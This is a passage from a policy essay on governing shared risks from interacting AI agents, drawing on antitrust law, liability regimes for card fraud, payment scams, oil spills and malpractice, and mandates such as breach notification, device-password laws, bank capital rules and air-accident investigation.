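Companies probably didn't do all this without outside pressure either, and the insiders who most want restraint don't claim that their companies can manage it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the Hugging Face intrusion as one of two reasons for slowing down, and urges every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. He also wants legislation, and thinks some kinds of coordination need government support. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the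 US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would suit a company in that position. That doesn't make a slowdown wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to set the pace.

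### Competition law

Companies that want to cooperate also face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Safety may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because such bidding would lead to dangerous work.

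A pause works best if companies commit to it, check on one another and penalise any that break it. Felstead observes that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk, but its rivals carry on.

Companies already face this danger. On 18 September 2026, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reply that his company would not wait for one.

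AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that wanted to form an ordinary cartel would also talk about safety. Felstead favours clearer protection for safety work but also opposes a general exemption, and wants a narrow, conditional one instead.

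But research on interacting agents doesn't require anyone to pause. Companies can pay for a shared test environment and publish the results without limiting anyone's output. Since 1984 a federal statute has required courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are not liable for triple damages. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Competition law is therefore a much better explanation for the lack of a joint slowdown than for the lack of research.

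Legal difficulties arise later, when companies want to act on the research findings. If a study showed that a limit on order sizes would stop rushes for flour, forty bakeries could prevent the next shortage by adopting the limit together. But they would be competing buyers agreeing on how much to buy, which could violate antitrust law. A marketplace that imposed the limit on everyone, or a regulator that required it, would face less legal risk.

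### Is system-wide harm too speculative?

A sceptic might say that companies neglect system-wide losses because these losses are a minor problem. The flash crash happened sixteen years ago and prices soon recovered, and neither of the 2026 incidents was a system-wide loss. But fraud and break-ins happen every day, and a security team that spends its budget preparing for rushes that never happen has less left to stop thieves.

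This is a strong objection to expensive restrictions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that kept AI agents out of wholesale markets would certainly be costly, and its benefit is unknown.

The sceptic's argument is weaker against research, because finding out whether the sceptic is right takes research. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and a system-wide failure would cost $10 billion. The programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by a tenth of a percentage point, or if it shows that the danger is small and saves firms from spending $10 million on protection they don't need.

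This kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything if one imagines a large enough loss. If the failure would cost $10 trillion, the programme would need to lower its probability by only one in a million to justify its cost, a change too small for anyone to detect. So people who want more money for this research should be able to name a result that would change their minds. For example, researchers could put a thousand purchasing agents, built on the models that firms now use, into a simulated market and feed them a false report of a shortage. If the agents usually start a rush to buy, that would count against the sceptic's view. If they rarely do, even when the researchers try hard to provoke one, some of the money should probably go to catching thieves instead.

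## Has liability made firms protect others in comparable cases?

Some of the best evidence on liability also concerns thieves, because lawmakers and card companies have changed who pays for fraud several times. These questions help in judging whether a change in liability worked. What outcome changed, and compared with what? Was the loss the firm's own, a traceable outside loss or a system-wide loss? What did the change cost? Which of the conditions it relied on are missing for AI agents? Choosing the comparison needs the most care, because fraud, oil spills and medical injuries rise and fall for many reasons, and a law that takes effect during a decline will look successful even if it did nothing.

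### Cash machines and disputed cards

The classic argument for liability is Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud, in which American banks had to disprove complaints and suffered less fraud than European banks. The American rule followed a dispute in which a court believed a customer over the bank's expert about whether she had made a withdrawal. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed electronic transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer, and many banks installed cameras at their machines. Cameras help catch thieves and also give banks evidence against false claims.

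Customers still have some reason to be careful. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, summarises the current US limits. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days loses at most $50, and one who takes longer can lose up to $500. A customer who does not report an unauthorised transaction within 60 days of receiving the statement may have to bear the full loss from any later ones.

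British banks used to answer complaints by insisting that their systems couldn't be at fault. They later admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, which in a country making a billion withdrawals a year meant about 30,000 errors. A rule that presumed the machine was right therefore made some honest customers pay. (British law has since moved towards the American position. Since 2009 a bank has had to refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or serious carelessness by the customer.)

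Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed failures in retail banking systems and found that most frauds came from mistakes in implementation and management, not from broken codes. A bank can correct such mistakes if it has a reason to look for them. This finding is consistent with the claim that banks managed the risk better when they bore the loss, but it doesn't measure how much better.

Tyler Moore, a security economist, tested the claim on newer data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses were far larger for crimes where banks aren't liable than for crimes where they are. Anderson's argument predicts this, but there are two other possible explanations. A customer who has already had a refund has less reason to complain to the FBI. Banks also tend to escape liability when victims send the money themselves, and that kind of fraud is harder for a bank to spot.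 Comparing losses at the same banks before and after a change in liability would be more convincing.

### The American switch to chip cards

On 1 October 2015, the American card networks changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud in shops. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually paid. From that date, the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. When the shop is liable, the bank recovers the money through a chargeback, which reverses the payment to the shop (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

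Shops bought the terminals, and chip payments rose from under 5 percent of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022 for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. The effect on fraud was weaker. Hayashi gives separate debit card figures for networks that traditionally asked for a PIN and those that traditionally asked for a signature.

| Fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit card payments | 2015 | 2021 |
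|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | $1.10 | About $1.60 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | $1.60 | $4.50 |

Counterfeiting fell by almost half on the PIN networks, but on the signature networks it fell until 2017 and then rose again. Hayashi suspects the rise came from criminals who hide card readers in fuel pumps and cash machines, then make copies with deliberately damaged chips so that the shop's terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. A chip also doesn't stop a thief from using the real card, as a PIN would, and many other countries introduced chips and PINs together. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about 10 cents per $10,000.

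The shift moved fraud losses from banks to shops more than it reduced them. By 2021, shops on the signature networks bore $7.90 of fraud per $10,000 and the issuing banks $4.30. The banks' losses had fallen although fraud had grown. Hayashi's figures leave out what shops spent on terminals, so they aren't enough to judge whether the switch was worth its cost.

Some fraud moved online, where a thief needs only the card's number. Data Protection Report's *The EMV liability shift is coming* (2015) had warned merchants to expect this, because it had happened in other countries. The Federal Reserve's payments study later found that in-person card fraud fell and remote card fraud rose between 2015 and 2016. In Britain, which adopted chips and PINs long before the United States, remote purchases accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to card fraud in 2025, according to Business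 Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). People also shop online far more than they used to, so chips can't explain all of that share.

The card networks knew which precaution they wanted shops to take, and they could check whether a shop had taken it. Nobody has yet built the equivalent of a chip terminal for AI agents from different firms, so anyone writing a similar rule to charge whichever firm lacked the right protection would first have to define that protection.

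### Who pays for payment scams in Britain

In a payment scam, which the industry calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks somebody into sending money, perhaps by posing as the victim's bank or by selling a car that doesn't exist. Because the victim approved the payment, the ordinary refund rules didn't apply. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 percent of their customers' losses, while most other firms together repaid 17 percent. But the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing, even though the loss was traceable, because the victims weren't its own customers.

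Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund up to £85,000, usually within five business days, and the receiving bank has had to bear half of the cost. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were careless, with exceptions for vulnerable people. Each bank pays half because of its place in the transaction, so nobody has to decide which was more at fault. Sharing the cost weakens each bank's incentive, but in the earlier worked example, a firm that bore half of the total loss still achieved most of the possible saving.

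The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation mainly compares the rule's first year with 2023.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses that banks repaid | 54% | 65% |
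| Yearly losses from scams that sent money abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses from scams through crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

After seasonal adjustment, losses on the main payment network were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group to compare them with, and scams could have fallen for other reasons. The Paypers' *UK Finance reports GBP 571.7 mln lost to fraud in first half* shows that cases were already down 16 percent in the first half of 2024, before the rule began. The trade body UK Finance credited that year's fall to better detection and public awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. However, banks had known the final rule since December 2023 and some had started to prepare, so the rule may also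 have caused part of the early fall.

The differences between firms are better evidence than the total. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size reduced that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23 percent, and some didn't reduce it at all. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had led a review of its controls because of the new liability, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

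Firms with very bad figures often improve without a new rule, because their luck evens out or because they catch up on basic controls. Luck can't explain much here, since the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money per pound as the best. Catching up could explain more. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall, which seems right. The Payment Systems Regulator is less careful and attributes the whole fall to the rule in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

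The new rules cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing scams. Their total bill for refunds stayed the same, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. If the rules caused the whole £73 million fall in losses, they produced a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report, and subtracts the £39 million rise in scams that sent money abroad, which the rules don't cover. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects the true figure to be positive, because it thinks fraud would otherwise have grown.

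Later figures are less encouraging. UK Finance's count of payment scam losses rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, as Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters. It then rose 22 percent, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when it happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for scams that predated the rule. This delay explains less of the 2026 rise, because scams that were reported quickly in those months happened long after the rule took effect in October 2024. Either fraud outside the rule grew or the first year's improvement is wearing off, and the totals don't show which.

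The refunds don't seem to have made customers reckless. Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), and only 24 percent of consumers surveyed in January 2025 had heard of the rule.

Liability also helped to create a market for protection. One founder of a fraud-detection company mentioned the banks' new liability in pitches to investors. Liability did much less for protection that banks have to build together. A bank will buy better software to avoid paying refunds, but it still can't be sure that other banks will join a shared system. Firms told Frontier Economics that sharing data on suspicious payments is worthwhile only once most of them take part, that small firms may pay more than they gain, and that efforts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled.

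The rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. About 69 percent of cases and 30 percent of losses begin on online platforms, and calls and text messages account for another 12 percent of cases and 31 percent of losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* calls for legal duties on online platforms. Banks want others to share their costs, but the complaint is fair, because a platform that removes a fake advertisement may protect hundreds of people from a scam but saves no money under this rule.

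### Tanker spills after 1990

Payment scams are frequent and mostly small, so they are easy to count but a poor guide to rare disasters. Oil spills are closer to the AI accidents people worry about. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

The Act made shipowners liable for much more after a spill, whether or not they had been careless. The usual limit for a large tanker rose from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's registered size, or from roughly $14 million to $114 million for a ship about as big as the Exxon Valdez. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and states may impose unlimited liability of their own. Owners also have to prove in advance that they can pay up to the limit, which partly solves the problem of judgment-proof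 firms. The Act also required double hulls, so that a ship might still hold its oil if the outer hull was torn.

Spills from tankers in American waters fell sharply in the early 1990s. Double hulls can't have caused most of that fall, because few ships had them yet. Helton (2014), in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers*, explains that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new ships but let recent single-hulled ones keep sailing until 1 January 2015 at the latest. The Act's higher liability applied much sooner.

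The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) lists liability as one of several causes of safer shipping, along with tougher action by the countries whose ports tankers use, stricter standards from the societies that certify ships, and better inspections by the companies that hire them. Liability may have caused some of these changes, since an oil company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to inspect a ship before hiring it. But large spills had been getting rarer worldwide since the 1970s, including where the Act didn't apply. Comparisons that start in 1989 also overstate the Act's effect, because a spill from a single ship made that year unusually bad.

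Soon after the Act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that some owners were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, and that industry officials thought some of these could make spills more likely. The industry had an interest in making the law sound dangerous, and spills fell anyway. Liability probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the inspections. Its cost is just as hard to isolate, because much of it went into insurance premiums and more careful sailing.

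An oil slick usually comes from one ship, and investigators can often match the oil to it. When they can't, a federal fund financed mainly by a per-barrel tax on oil pays for the clean-up. The fund helps people on the affected coast, but the tax gives a careful shipowner no advantage over a careless one. A flat charge on AI agents has the same defect.

### Doctors and malpractice

The evidence that liability improves medical care is weak, even though medicine should be a favourable case because an injured patient usually knows who provided the treatment. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and found that most showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. They found no evidence that liability risk was related to avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Of the twelve studies that used other measures,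 such as patient safety and satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objected that the review had pooled studies of very different things, including small changes in state law, insurance premiums and numbers of claims, which could hide a real effect. Doctors often misunderstand the law and don't react to actual differences in their exposure to liability, so a reform may change nothing because few doctors noticed it. Most of this research also compares more liability with less, so it can't show what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all.

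Doctors also have weaker incentives to prevent injuries than their legal liability implies. Insurance pays most claims, and premiums usually depend more on a doctor's specialty and location than on their record. Few injured patients sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study of 1984 New York hospital records found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If outsiders in the worked example recovered only 2 percent of their losses, the firm would spend about $244,000 on precautions, only slightly more than the $216,000 it would spend with no liability. Malpractice law also leads some doctors to avoid risky patients or order needless tests to protect themselves.

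*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found one exception. Treatment seemed to improve when states raised the legal standard of care for doctors, and it didn't get worse when states capped damages. This suggests that a clear and demanding standard may matter more than the size of the award. Courts still lack such a standard for interacting AI agents.

Deaths from anaesthesia, by contrast, fell after a joint study of old malpractice claims. Lawsuits may have helped more there by leaving a record to study than by frightening individual doctors.

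### Weil's proposal for disasters that no firm could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to play a much larger role in AI than it has in any of these cases. In an essay for Noema, he compares advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities that often carry strict liability. Strict liability wouldn't be enough, though, because a large enough disaster would leave any company unable to pay the damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

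Weil proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same danger. In an invented example, an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a related $100 billion disaster. The expected cost is $100,000 for the accident and $10 million for the disaster. Ordinary liability covers the accident but very little of the disaster. Because the accident has only a 1 percent chance of happening, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million award to make the company bear the disaster's expected cost. The company must also be able to pay, so Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

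American law would make the award in the example hard to obtain. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. This one is a hundred times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high, the company would owe $10 billion.

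A company could also avoid the punitive damages by preventing the $10 million accident with a narrow fix that leaves the disaster just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That makes sense in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number that nobody knows. A billion-dollar award would also give companies a powerful reason to keep quiet about near misses. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, but a company facing an award that large might not disclose its role.

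Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people, and that it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know their systems best. The chip card case supports the other side on this last point, because the card networks chose the precaution themselves and used liability to make shops adopt it.

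The historical cases support Weil's proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance better than the more ambitious proposal for punitive damages. British banks took more care once they had to pay without proof of fault, and tanker owners probably did too. Tanker owners must also prove they can pay, which is a useful precedent for compulsory insurance. None of these cases tests whether punitive damages for a small accident can prevent a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

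Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil gives two examples of risks that liability handles badly. One is a disaster that comes without smaller accidents first. The other is a race in which one developer's progress leads its rivals to rush and take less care, since no court could fairly hold the first developer liable for what the others then do. A shortage caused by forty firms' purchasing agents raises a similar difficulty. Punitive damages wouldn't help the bakery that ran out of flour, because they only add to an existing award and the bakery has none.

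The British rule on payment scams is a more useful model for such cases, because it makes firms pay based on their role, regardless of who caused the loss. Lawmakers could decide in advance that when agents' orders empty a marketplace, the marketplace pays half the losses of customers who ordered normally, and the agents' owners split the other half in proportion to what their agents bought. The marketplace would then have a reason to limit order sizes.

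But a bank transfer leaves a record of the amount, the sending bank and the receiving bank, whereas a bakery's lost week of trade is open to argument. Officials would have to distinguish a rush from an ordinary shortage, and the rule would sometimes punish firms that had bought early for good reasons. Scammers' move to payments abroad suggests that some firms would also switch to marketplaces that the law didn't cover.

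## Have mandates reduced shared risks in comparable cases?

A rule that splits the cost of a shortage between marketplaces and agents' owners leaves firms to choose their own precautions. Lawmakers can also mandate precautions by requiring firms to meet a standard, take a specified step or disclose information. These requirements apply whether or not a firm has harmed anyone, so victims don't have to find somebody to sue. But lawmakers have to know what to require, and the same questions about evidence and cost apply to mandates as to liability.

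### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring firms to tell people when a breach has exposed their personal data. Losses to people outside the firm can in principle be traced to the breach, but the victims usually can't trace them. In a survey for the Federal Trade Commission, 56 percent of identity theft victims didn't know how the thief had got their details. Legislators hoped that people who were warned would protect their accounts, and that firms would improve their security to avoid having to send warnings.

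*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. Because states passed disclosure laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a state that had just adopted one with the change over the same months in states that hadn't. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. A draft of the paper gives an estimate of 5.7 percent, with a range of about 2 to 10 percent. States might have passed laws because identity theft was rising, which would make it harder to isolate the laws' effect, but the researchers found that states with more identity theft didn't pass them sooner.

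The published summary describes this as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the reports covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. If breaches caused 35 percent of cases, the highest figure the summary gives, a 6.1 percent fall in the total would mean the laws prevented about one breach-related theft in six. That seems a large effect for letters that 44 percent of victims ignored, according to a survey cited in the draft.

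The effect may also have been brief. In the draft, it appears clearly about a year after a law took effect but not at six or eighteen months, and strict laws did no better than lax ones. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an even earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a fall of only 2 percent.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, followed the states for longer and studied the laws' provisions separately. Kesari compared states that adopted a provision with "synthetic" twins, which are weighted averages of states without it, chosen to match the adopting states' earlier trends in identity theft. Kesari took the gap that opened after adoption as the provision's effect.

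| What the law requires or allows | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must tell the people affected (a state's first law) | −5.6% |
| Firms must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must give notice by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Firms must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| Firms must report even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.9% |

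Kesari thinks a warning does most good when it reaches someone with the skill and resources to act on it. The last row is harder to explain. People who get many letters about harmless breaches may stop reading them, or the letters may lead more people to report thefts. The method can't distinguish between these explanations. Some comparisons between states have also found no fall in the number or size of breaches.

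There is also reason to doubt that embarrassment drives firms to improve. In September 2014 Home Depot, an American chain of hardware stores, admitted that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from its customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 of its stores that had a Lowe's, its main rival, within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have dropped more where they could easily shop elsewhere. The researchers found no such drop. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15 percent, but the estimate for store visits rules out much more than 5 percent. (This is one retailer over eleven weeks, and banks usually refund card fraud, so its customers had little to be angry about.)

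Lawsuits don't make companies pay the full cost of data breaches either. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) puts the cost to victims of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, at up to $1.72 billion, more than double the company's settlement.

### Passwords on cameras and baby monitors

Breach laws concern data that a firm holds about its own customers or staff, but makers of connected devices can endanger people who have never dealt with them. In 2016 three Americans wrote Mirai, a program that searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and tried about 60 common factory passwords on each. It took over hundreds of thousands of devices. That October an attacker used some of them to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for hours.

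The cameras still worked, so their owners noticed little. The makers had saved money by giving whole product lines the same password, and they paid almost none of the outage's costs. On some models the owner could not change the password. That made this case worse than the one Varian described in 2000, in which a computer's owner could at least have bought software to protect strangers.

Since 29 April 2024, Britain has required each connected device sold to consumers to have a unique password or let the user set one. The maker must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long it will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The password rule is cheap to follow and easy to check. The update rule is weaker, because a maker can comply by announcing a very short period.

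The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most hardware and software with a digital connection. Its full product standards apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, and within a month for an incident, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The duty also applies to organisations that look after open-source software, as far as they are involved in developing the products, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting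 Platform Factsheet* (2026).

Manufacturers file reports through one website. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was live by mid-September. National response teams then share the reports with one another, though the European Commission allows a team to delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds. This exception makes sense because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers.

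No published study seems to show whether the British or the European rules have reduced attacks. The European reporting duties are less than three months old. The British rules apply only to new products, but older devices stay in use for years, and infected devices in other countries can still attack British websites. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, made up largely of hacked routers and cameras, launched attacks tens of times larger than Mirai's. That doesn't show the rules failed, because they didn't cover many of those devices. A fair test would count infected devices by country and year of sale, and check whether infections fell faster among British devices after April 2024.

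Rules of this kind could deal with one failure between AI agents by setting a standard that requires every agent to ignore instructions from unfamiliar sources. That would also protect the other agents it interacts with. The Cyber Resilience Act may already oblige an agent's maker to report a vulnerability to such instructions if attackers exploit it and the agent counts as a product sold in the EU. A rush to buy flour would give the maker no flaw to report, because no attacker has exploited anything.

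### What regulators did about banks after 2008

A failing bank can bring down the banks that lent to it and frighten depositors elsewhere, while its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Before 2008, regulators mostly asked whether each bank was safe on its own. In 2011 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, agreed that the banks whose failure would hurt others most should hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors suffer any. Few other mandates come so close to charging firms for the system-wide losses they could cause.

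The committee scores each bank on five equally weighted features: size, ties to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard its services would be to replace. The score on each is roughly the bank's share of the total for the world's large banks. A bank with 4 percent of every total scores 400 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and must add 2 percentage points to its capital ratio, or $20 billion of capital if it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

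Economists have also developed measures based on share prices, including SRISK, which estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a deep fall in the stock market. Suppose a bank owes $900 billion, its shares are worth $100 billion, and their value would halve in such a fall. The bank would then have $50 billion of capital against $950 billion of assets. If a sound bank needs 8 percent, or $76 billion, the bank would be $26 billion short. The shortfall matters to everyone else because it occurs when other banks are short too and nobody wants to buy or rescue a rival.

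In a bank stress test, a regulator invents a recession and estimates what each large bank would lose in it. Because the banks all face the same recession, the regulator can see whether they have all made the same bet, which no bank could tell from its own books. The first American test, in 2009, covered 19 banks and found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital.

The capital ratio at the largest American banks more than doubled in the decade after 2009, and these banks kept lending through the pandemic of 2020. But governments and central banks gave borrowers enormous support that year, so it was a poor test of the rules. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had grown so quickly that it had not yet faced a Federal Reserve stress test. The 2022 test might have missed the problem anyway, because its scenario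 was a recession with low interest rates.

Researchers have also found that some large banks lower their scores by shrinking the scored activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and expanding them again in January. Using averages over the whole year would make this harder.

Some of the risk has moved to other lenders. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that banks subject to stress tests lent less to small firms, especially risky ones, and charged them more. Total lending didn't fall, because smaller banks took over the customers. The share of American mortgages made by nonbank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) attributed about 60 percent of that growth to heavier regulation of banks in general, of which the surcharge is a small part. This shift can make the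 system safer if the new lenders are small and fail separately, but it can also hide the risk, because many of them borrow from the banks they replaced.

A charge on firms with many AI agents would similarly shift activity to small operators and people running open models at home. It would also need data that nobody collects. Banks file detailed accounts in a common form, but no regulator knows how many of a marketplace's purchasing agents run on the same model or use the same stock reports. The stress test looks easier to copy. A regulator could tell each large operator to run its agents through the same false report of a shortage, then add up the orders. Forty orders that each look reasonable might total twice what the warehouse holds. This test would still miss how agents react to one another's purchases, so the regulator would eventually have to run the agents together in one simulated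 market.

Regulators can also set rules for the venue where agents interact. After the flash crash, they made American exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. Such rules apply no matter who caused the move, but pauses in different securities can interact. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some of the shares in those funds were also paused or slow to open, so traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth, and some fund prices fell much further than the shares inside them.

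### Investigating air accidents

Standards and stress tests deal with dangers that somebody has already imagined. Aviation regulators also have a way to learn from dangers that nobody imagined. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were heading for each other above Überlingen in southern Germany. Each carried a device that detects other aircraft and coordinates with their devices so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The devices told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but a controller who didn't know this told the second crew to descend. The second crew followed the controller and the first followed its device, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

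German investigators found that the international rules had been incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The rules now give priority to the device's instruction. The failure was miscoordination of the kind Hammond and colleagues describe, and inspecting either aircraft alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It has been independent of the aviation regulator since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and the board can demand other evidence. The manufacturer and the airline help with the technical work, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. Firms have less to fear from an honest inquiry because courts can't admit the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in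 a suit for damages, although victims can use much of the factual evidence.

Pilots and controllers also report near misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the regulator set up a national reporting system. It had NASA run the system because pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an honest mistake within ten days normally escapes a penalty.

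Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that airline passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, simulators, weather radar and ground-proximity warnings all contributed, and airlines had their own reasons to want them, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. Accident investigators recommended some of these improvements, so it is impossible to separate the effect of investigations from that of the technology. Every country with much air traffic investigates its accidents, so there is no comparison group either.

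Reports also reduce risk only if somebody reads them and acts. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The board then found that existing records showed helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years, including 85 times when they came very close.

### What AI law requires in December 2026

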